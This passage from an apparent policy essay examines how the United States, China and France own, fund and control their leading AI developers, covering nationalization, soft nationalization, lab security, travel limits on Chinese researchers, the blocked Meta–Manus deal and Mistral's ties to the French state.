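The nearest precedent is the government's stake in Intel. In August 2025, two weeks after Trump called for the chipmaker's chief executive to resign, the government acquired 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. It paid with money Intel was already due to receive, mostly grants for building factories. The price was $20.47 a share, below the market price of about $25. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received warrants for another 5 percent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its factories.

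A similar stake in Anthropic would cost far more. At $95 a share, its price on the afternoon of its stock market debut, 10 percent of the company was worth at least $165 billion, more than 18 times what the government paid for its Intel stake. The government has no unpaid grants of that size to exchange for shares. Congress would have to provide the money, or a developer would have to exchange shares for something else, such as a guarantee, federal land or a license. A developer that needed the license might find it difficult to say no.

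A government shareholding would give taxpayers part of the profits if AI companies became enormously valuable. This is a stronger reason for a shareholding than control, because the government already learns about unreleased models through testing and can impose conditions through its contracts. A stake like the one it took in Intel would add little to that knowledge or influence. An ordinary tax on profits would also raise money from successful companies, without requiring officials to pick them in advance.

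Owning shares in AI developers would make it harder for the state to regulate them. Suppose the state held 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and its experts wanted to keep a dangerous model off the market. If an order to do so reduced the company's value by 5 percent, the state's stake would lose $5 billion in value. An official might hesitate to give the order, or might be quicker to act against a competitor in which the state owned nothing. Holding equal shares in every leading developer would reduce the favoritism but increase the reluctance to regulate any of them.

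The state would have a similar conflict as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy shares in MP Materials, a producer of rare earth metals, and guaranteed a ten-year minimum price for its output. That made sense for a company trying to survive against subsidized Chinese suppliers. In AI, where OpenAI and its competitors have been cutting prices, an agency that favored the company it partly owned could pay more for a worse model.

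Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder might hurt its foreign sales, which had made up 76 percent of its revenue the year before. American AI developers would face the same risk if the government took large stakes in them, and their foreign customers already had reason to worry about Washington after the June export directive.

Ownership and control can be separate, as the table shows. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which cost it nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants.

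| Arrangement | If the company prospers | If the company fails | Control for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | No direct return | The state has already paid | Only the conditions of the credit |
| Loan guarantee | A fee, if the state charged one | The state repays the lender | What the loan agreement allows |
| Guarantee with warrants | A fee and some of the rise in share price | The state repays the lender | What the loan agreement allows |
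| Minority shareholding | A share of the gains | The state loses what it paid | Votes, unless it gives them up |
| Golden share | No direct return | No direct loss | A veto over listed decisions |
| Full ownership | All of the gains | All of the losses | Complete |

### Three references to a government takeover

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start its own project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2027 or 2028. He expected the best researchers from the leading labs to move into a secure facility and work under a government chain of command. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, so the state would not have to seize them, and that they could work with the government much as Boeing works with the Pentagon. His main reasons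 for a government project were that a startup cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service and that no private executive should command something so powerful.

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give the industry's orders the military's highest priority rating, but it did not propose a takeover. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plant and decided what to do with the plutonium.

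A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this as an early sign of contingency planning, not as a policy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used similar language in a 2025 bill that would have told the Energy Department to prepare options.

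A takeover would be extremely expensive because the Constitution requires fair compensation for property that the government takes. At the prices investors paid in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $2.9 trillion, more than half of the federal government's revenue in 2025. The government would also have to honor Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments or persuade suppliers to cancel them. The president would probably need Congress's approval, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

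### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization means increasing state control over companies that stay privately owned. The idea arose in 2024 as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Its supporters argue that the US government mainly wants control over uses of AI that affect national security, and can get it by combining reporting rules, security requirements, limits on customers, government work and perhaps some shareholdings. They say buying the companies would cause political and legal problems and make the government responsible for chatbots and office software it doesn't want to run.

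The Cairo Review describes how such control could grow in stages. The state would first demand information about models and computing clusters. It would then set conditions on training and release, and later bring the labs into classified work, with priority access to chips and power. Formal nationalization would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred. The magazine lists possible triggers: a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

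Two of those triggers have arguably occurred already, with Mythos and the military's reported use of Claude in Iran. The US government responded with export controls, a supply-chain designation and requests for early access, but did not take over a company. Its behavior in 2026 therefore fits soft nationalization much better than Aschenbrenner's forecast, although the years he named have not yet arrived.

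This record may be a poor guide to a worse crisis. If officials came to believe that a lab was close to building a system that could overpower other countries, they might care much less about the price and the legal objections. American governments have taken drastic steps before when they feared a collapse. In 2009 the federal government became the majority owner of General Motors, though it had no long-standing wish to run the company. It sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of about $11 billion.

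### Whether the staff would stay

Even a government willing to pay might not get what it wanted. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that coercion would destroy the lab's main advantage, which is a small number of researchers and how well they work together. Many of these researchers are already rich, some chose their employer for ideological reasons, and California law lets them move freely to a competitor. Meta hired away top researchers with enormous pay packages, but by early 2026 it still had not regained a place among the leading American labs.

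The essay describes a hypothetical dispute in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Employees first become slower and more cautious. A few senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, resign, and the company has to reorganize. Investors fear political interference, so the company can no longer raise enough to pay for its computing contracts. The government guarantees the loans and demands board seats, reports and security clearances in return. These conditions slow the research further, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors. On this account, government loan guarantees could lead to nationalization without anyone planning it.

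One step of this story, in which political risk deters investors, has not happened so far. Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Although the company had already been through a Pentagon boycott and an 18-day shutdown, investors bought a record amount of its shares, and the price rose on the first day. They may have trusted the courts, or expected the government to need Anthropic more than it disliked the company. None of the government's actions in 2026 went as far as the compelled retraining described in the essay, so the episode tests only the early stages of the argument.

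Whether the prediction about employees holds also depends on where they could go. If the state took over one lab, its researchers could move to another, but if it took over all of them, they would have to leave the field, emigrate or stay. A real emergency might also persuade researchers to stay. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Losing a few senior people may also do less damage than it once did because, as Lohn observed, more of a lab's knowledge is now in writing.

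### Security in a single project

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, compared having one Western frontier AI project with having several in a 2024 analysis. It could not tell whether centralization would improve security or slow the race, and opposed centralization mainly because it would concentrate power.

One argument for combining the labs into a single project is better security. If five developers hold equally good models and each faces an independent 20 percent risk of theft by a foreign state, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 67 percent. A single project would have one set of weights to protect, fewer staff with access and constant help from the NSA. It would also have less need to connect its best model to the internet for paying customers.

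But foreign intelligence services would concentrate on a single merged project, and one successful theft would give them everything. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, including its laboratory at Los Alamos. Much of the benefit is also available without a merger. If mandatory standards cut each lab's risk to 10 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 41 percent. A single project would have to keep its own risk below that to do better. This seems achievable, but probably not against the thousand-person operation that RAND describes at its highest level.

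### Races at home and abroad

Competition among American labs gives each a reason to release models early and ignore safety warnings, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did. A single project would remove that pressure and could pool the labs' resources. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together were using about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. If it had a long lead over China, the project could stop for several months to fix a dangerous model.

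A government project might not stop, however. The commission called for a program dedicated to "racing to" general intelligence, so its managers would have been judged by speed. If Washington openly declared a national project, Beijing would also learn that Washington expected AI to decide the balance of power, and China would have more reason to speed up. Secrecy would not help much, because China would notice when hundreds of well-known researchers suddenly stopped publishing.

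If moving staff, combining computer systems and completing security checks for the merger took half a year, the project could lose most of the months-long lead it was meant to protect. A government that wanted less reckless competition at home could instead apply the same safety rules to every developer, without choosing one research plan for the whole country.

### Concentration of power

Aschenbrenner's political argument deserves serious consideration. A few executives, whom voters cannot remove, already decide how some of the most capable systems behave. A government project would answer to a president, congressional committees and the courts. If AI became as important as nuclear weapons, few people would want a company's shareholders to control it.

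Those checks work poorly on secret projects. Harry Truman learned the full story of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945, even though he had been vice president and had earlier led a Senate investigation into military spending. A classified AI project would also be hard to supervise, and the AI could be far more useful than a bomb for controlling a population. A president could use it to monitor opponents or to do work that now requires the cooperation of thousands of officials, any of whom might refuse an illegal order.

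Having several private labs provides a limited check on the government. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans did not prevent that use, because the Pentagon found another supplier. But the refusal started a public argument, led to two court rulings and forced officials to defend what they wanted. Competing labs can also test one another's claims, as Anthropic did when it ran Amazon's jailbreak on other companies' models. In a single national project, the people who built a model, bought it, judged its safety and decided whom to use it against would all work for the government.

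## How China and France treat their leading AI companies

China's best-known AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are private companies, and the government has not taken any of them over. It has reportedly told some of their engineers to get permission before going abroad, and in 2026 it forced Meta to give up a startup with Chinese founders. Mistral AI is the only French company trying to compete with the leading labs, and the French government supports it mainly as an investor and customer.

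### China's ways of steering a private lab

The Cairo Review describes the Chinese approach as steering, in which officials influence a company through rules, resources and contracts without owning it.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities. Under a technical standard, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer, including politically forbidden ones, and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration. The rules do not cover models that a lab uses only internally, so Chinese officials learn less about unreleased models from registration than American officials learn from the voluntary testing that labs do with them.

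Data rules give the state another way to control companies. In 2021, China's internet regulator announced a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed its shares in New York. Nye and Sun (2026), in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy*, recount that the regulator fined Didi $1.2 billion the following year and kept some of its reasons secret. In September 2026 the same regulator was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing the American site Gizmodo. If that report is correct, Beijing took Anthropic's accusation seriously enough to investigate it, at least where Chinese data might have gone abroad.

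The Chinese state also influences AI companies' access to computing power and their choice of chips. China's latest five-year plan provides for public purchasing and leasing of computing services, and the government has pressed companies to use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips after officials encouraged it to, but had persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

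Chinese state shareholdings are usually small. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a board seat. Funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in March 2025. Local governments are also customers and have built DeepSeek's models into their own systems. The Communist Party has branches in many private companies. Its leader, Xi Jinping, invited DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

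### Why Beijing might avoid a takeover

The Cairo Review gives two explanations for why Beijing has not taken over its leading AI labs. First, a takeover could ruin what makes a lab useful. Its engineers might leave, its research would slow down, and it could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Second, the government has so many ways to control a private lab that owning it would add little.

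These explanations lead to different predictions. A government worried mainly about innovation would avoid measures that frighten engineers and founders, whereas one that had no need for ownership would use such measures whenever it saw a security risk. The travel limits fit the second explanation better, because they are unpopular with the people a lab needs. An earlier case also supports it. In 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them. Ma later gave up control, but the state did not take over the company.

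Fear of damaging the industry probably still influences the Chinese government. Chinese policy documents promise better pay for researchers and support for private firms, and the government allowed private investors to buy back the startup it had taken from Meta. But the DeepSeek chip episode suggests that government steering can also slow a lab down. According to the Cairo Review, China's main risk is that controls grow gradually until they discourage talent and experiments.

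The Review predicts harsher measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted official guidance, or if there were a war over Taiwan. Even then, in its assessment, Beijing would first tighten licenses, place more officials inside the company and control its supply of computing power.

### Travel limits on AI staff

According to the first reports, in March 2025, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of important research staff. DeepSeek's R1 model had made it famous two months earlier. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* presented this as a government measure, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* stated that nobody had established whether the company or the state had ordered it. Officials in Zhejiang, High-Flyer's home province,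 were also screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers.

The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that month that Chinese authorities were advising AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travelers would reveal secrets, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, and that the United States might detain executives to gain leverage over China. The fear of detention had some basis, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at the request of the United States.

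By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. Founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for foreign trips, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Some engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need permission. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Under the new practice, officials chose whom to restrict based on each person's importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

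In September, according to a second Bloomberg report summarized in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. An executive whose family stays at home has a strong reason to return. The rule was not a general travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the relatives of every restricted person.

The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May. The evidence therefore comes from anonymous sources, though several news organizations have reported similar practices over 18 months.

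A regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026, provides a partial legal basis for barring AI researchers from leaving China. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop a citizen from leaving if they have broken rules, such as those on exporting technology, in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". It limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security, an exception that could easily apply to an AI researcher.

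CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control organization, finds that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for banning people from leaving on national security grounds. But the article requires a violation, and knowing how to train a good model is not one. *841 号令深度解读* (2026), by the Chinese lawyers 宋 and 管, likewise concludes that the regulation does not generally require people to get approval before leaving. The reported rule for AI staff must therefore rest on some other authority, or on pressure that a company and its employees are unwilling to resist.

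The asset here is researchers' knowledge, so keeping them in China makes sense if they still know more than their foreign counterparts. But restricting their travel has a drawback that grows with time. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may decide to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to face the restrictions. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, who thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. China's limits mostly trap its own citizens, but they could leave a lab with fewer good researchers, as could American security clearances, which would drive away foreign staff.

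### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes code and prepares reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched the product in March 2025. Within months it had raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark, moved its headquarters and about 40 core engineers to Singapore, and laid off most of its staff in China. On December 29 Meta announced that it was buying the company, for more than $2 billion.

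Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* examines how China claimed authority over an American company's purchase of a formally Singaporean one. The acquired company's engineers had developed its technology, data and methods in China, and officials treated these as subject to Chinese law even after the company moved.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. It questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules, and the authorities then told them they could not leave the country, according to three people cited by the Financial Times (Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026)). Both men lived in Singapore. Beijing could now keep in China two people on whom much of the company's value depended, whatever Singapore's courts might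 have thought of China's claim.

On April 27, in a one-sentence decision, the commission's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026)). According to Nye and Sun, it was the commission's first public refusal under this review system, which began in 2011. China also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export freely, but the commission did not cite any entry on it. The investment review let the government stop a transfer of technology that the list did not mention.

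Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems. The founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some of the data its users had created since the sale. A person close to the company told reporters that its earlier investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), had paid Meta $2 billion for the shares (Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026)). The founders took charge again on September 1. Manus had also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

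So Beijing ended American ownership of the company without spending public money, and Meta apparently recovered most of what it had paid.

It is less certain whether China kept an important technology. 宋 (2026) argues in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* that Manus had built its product on other companies' models and open-source software, and that others could copy its technical framework fairly easily. Its real advantages were a well-designed product and early fame among users worldwide. According to 宋, the large model developers added agents to their own products while Manus was changing owners, so the company the government was protecting lost much of that advantage and became less valuable.

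Beijing's decision to block the purchase makes more sense as a warning to other founders. Many Chinese startups had considered doing what Manus did, developing a product at home, moving to Singapore and selling to an American buyer. Dylan Loh of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University saw a signal that Beijing would act against the loss of talent, data, technology and capital (NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, insisted in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI* that the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. It also mentioned commentators who found the decision reasonable because selling all of Manus to foreign investors carried significant risk. The central issue was therefore ownership. A Chinese company could still serve foreign customers,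 as Manus does, but could not freely sell itself to an American competitor.

### Why China lets its companies give models away

Although the Chinese government restricts engineers' holidays, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, which anyone in the United States can download.

Because weights soon lose their value, a developer gives up little by publishing them. It also benefits when programmers around the world learn to use the model, report its faults and build products on it. A lab with too few chips to serve millions of foreign customers can let them run the model on their own hardware. Free models also force American companies to compete with a price of zero, which hurts them more than it hurts a Chinese lab that earned little abroad.

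Open weights also have a political benefit, since foreign governments worried by the Fable 5 shutdown can keep using a downloaded model whatever Washington or Beijing decides. At home, they remove a problem that the Pentagon had with Anthropic, because the Chinese army can run the models without a contract that the developer could refuse or attach conditions to. Chinese military purchasing documents mention DeepSeek's models. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the defense industry, but this may reveal little about where their models are used.

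Chinese companies had commercial reasons to release their model weights for free. Meta had shown before DeepSeek did that free weights attract developers. The Chinese state endorsed the practice after it succeeded, so the releases were not entirely a government plan. Alibaba has also kept some of its most capable models closed.

American companies using Chinese models include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described in November 2026. The models appealed to companies because they were cheap, performed well and could be freely adapted. The chairs feared a dependence that would take years to reverse. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models to replace them.

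Their concern fits Ding and Dafoe's reasoning about dependency, but the danger is smaller than with an imported chip, because China could withhold only future models. Hidden flaws are a more serious worry, because a buyer cannot easily find them by inspecting the weights. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the* (2026), in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, argues against restrictions, saying they make American startups pay more. The magazine has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the House report's account of why companies choose these models supports it.

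The supply of free models may not last. On December 3, 2026, a day after the NSA urged American operators to replace their encryption faster, DeepSeek said it would write criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models. The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026) connects the decision with fears that rapid progress in AI could harm society. DeepSeek presented this as its own policy, and the announcement did not itself restrict access. If the company does hold back its strongest models, the argument that weights soon lose their value will explain Chinese policy less well. A model that can find serious weaknesses in software or encryption might be worth more to the state as a secret, at least for a few months, than as a free product that earns goodwill.

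### Mistral and the French state

Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company trained early models partly on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the European Union helped fund, and publishes the weights of many of its models.

By the fall of 2025, Mistral's largest known investor was ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, rather than the French state. That September, ASML invested €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, and received about 11 percent of the shares. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, also took part, as did Nvidia and several American venture capital firms. ASML's money reduced Mistral's need for American capital. ASML also has more reason than a financial investor to care whether Europe has its own AI company, but it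 is a commercial shareholder and can sell its stake.

The French state helps Mistral more as a customer. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on computers under French control. Mistral also works with France's public employment service and with Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and software. In a television interview in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron advised viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

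Mistral has not publicly demanded limits on military use like the two that led to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, so nobody knows how the French government would respond to a refusal. When a government uses a domestic supplier on domestic computers, a foreign country cannot cut off the service, but the supplier itself can still refuse.

Public money also supports computing. Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX are partners in a planned 1.4-gigawatt data center campus near Paris, due to start operating in 2028. In March 2026 Bpifrance was among the banks that lent Mistral $830 million for a smaller data center with 13,800 Nvidia chips. France's effort to become independent therefore relies on American chips and partly on money from the Gulf. Although France can protect Mistral from a foreign buyer, it can't guarantee the company's supply of chips.

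European rules have both burdened and helped Mistral. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for general-purpose models. Mistral had lobbied for that position with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company. The final act included obligations, but it exempts open models from some of them unless the models pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025, Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the act. The rules also help Mistral attract customers, because a European hospital or ministry may prefer a supplier that falls entirely under European law. EU limits on state aid make it hard for the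 French government to subsidize one company.

### How far Mistral trails the leaders

One can estimate Mistral's delay by asking when a leading lab first achieved the same score on a test.

| Test | Mistral's score and date | Similar score from a leading lab | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 American mathematics contest | 73.6% (Magistral Medium, June 2025) | 74% (OpenAI's o1, September 2024) | 9 months |
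| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 72.2% (Devstral 2, December 2025) | 72.7% (Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025) | Under 7 months |

These figures come from the developers, and each covers one skill. DeepSeek's small distilled model had already scored almost as well as Magistral on the mathematics contest in January 2025, so Mistral was behind the Chinese labs as well. In 2026 the best open models were Chinese and trailed the frontier by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, so Mistral's open models must have trailed by more.

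The second delay is shorter than the first, but the two tests measure different skills, so they cannot show that the gap is closing. There is also no good reason to credit public support, because most of the large sum Mistral raised in 2025 came from ASML, and the big public-backed data centers were not yet running when it trained the models in the table.

The difference in computing power may explain why the support has not done more. If each of the 13,800 new chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, the data center equals about 35,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Anthropic was using about 34 times that capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic also raised $13 billion in the same month that Mistral raised €1.7 billion. French support has more plausibly helped Mistral stay independent and win customers who care where their supplier is based. A model half a year behind may be good enough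 for drafting documents or searching military archives, but it would be a poor defense against hackers who use the newest one.

### Ownership, foreign buyers and the right to refuse

The three governments differ less over who owns the labs than over what the owners and staff may do.

| | China | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Mostly private, with some small state holdings | Private, with a minority holding by Bpifrance | Private |
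| Foreign investment | The state can undo a purchase, even of a company that has moved abroad | The economy ministry must approve sensitive purchases | The president can block or undo a purchase |
| Staff | Some need permission to travel | Free to leave | Free to leave, but export controls limit what they may share |
| Refusing or suing the state | No known case by a leading AI lab | Courts are available, but Mistral has not tested them | Anthropic has done both, with mixed results |

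China, France and the United States can all stop a foreign takeover. In France, a buyer from outside the EU generally needs approval to acquire more than 25 percent of the votes in an unlisted company that works on sensitive technology, including AI. ASML, as a European buyer, would need approval only to take control. China may also restrict smaller investments. It reportedly planned to require official consent before Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance accept American capital, according to *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*. Since January 2025, the United States has also barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers of advanced AI.

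Companies have more legal recourse after a prohibition in the United States than in China. Under China's foreign investment law, a security review decision is final, so Meta could not appeal the one-sentence order. American presidents can also prohibit foreign purchases, and courts cannot review the president's decision itself. But in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. Ralls later settled with the government.

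A Chinese developer that disagrees with officials can argue in private, delay or do the minimum. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia's chips suggests that such resistance sometimes works, but it leaves no public record and no ruling that another company could rely on. France has independent courts, but its defense law allows the government to requisition goods and services during a serious threat, with compensation. That power is closer to the American Defense Production Act than to anything Mistral has faced so far. Mistral would have a legal right to refuse the government, but it would also have strong commercial reasons to comply, because the French state is its lender, shareholder and military customer.
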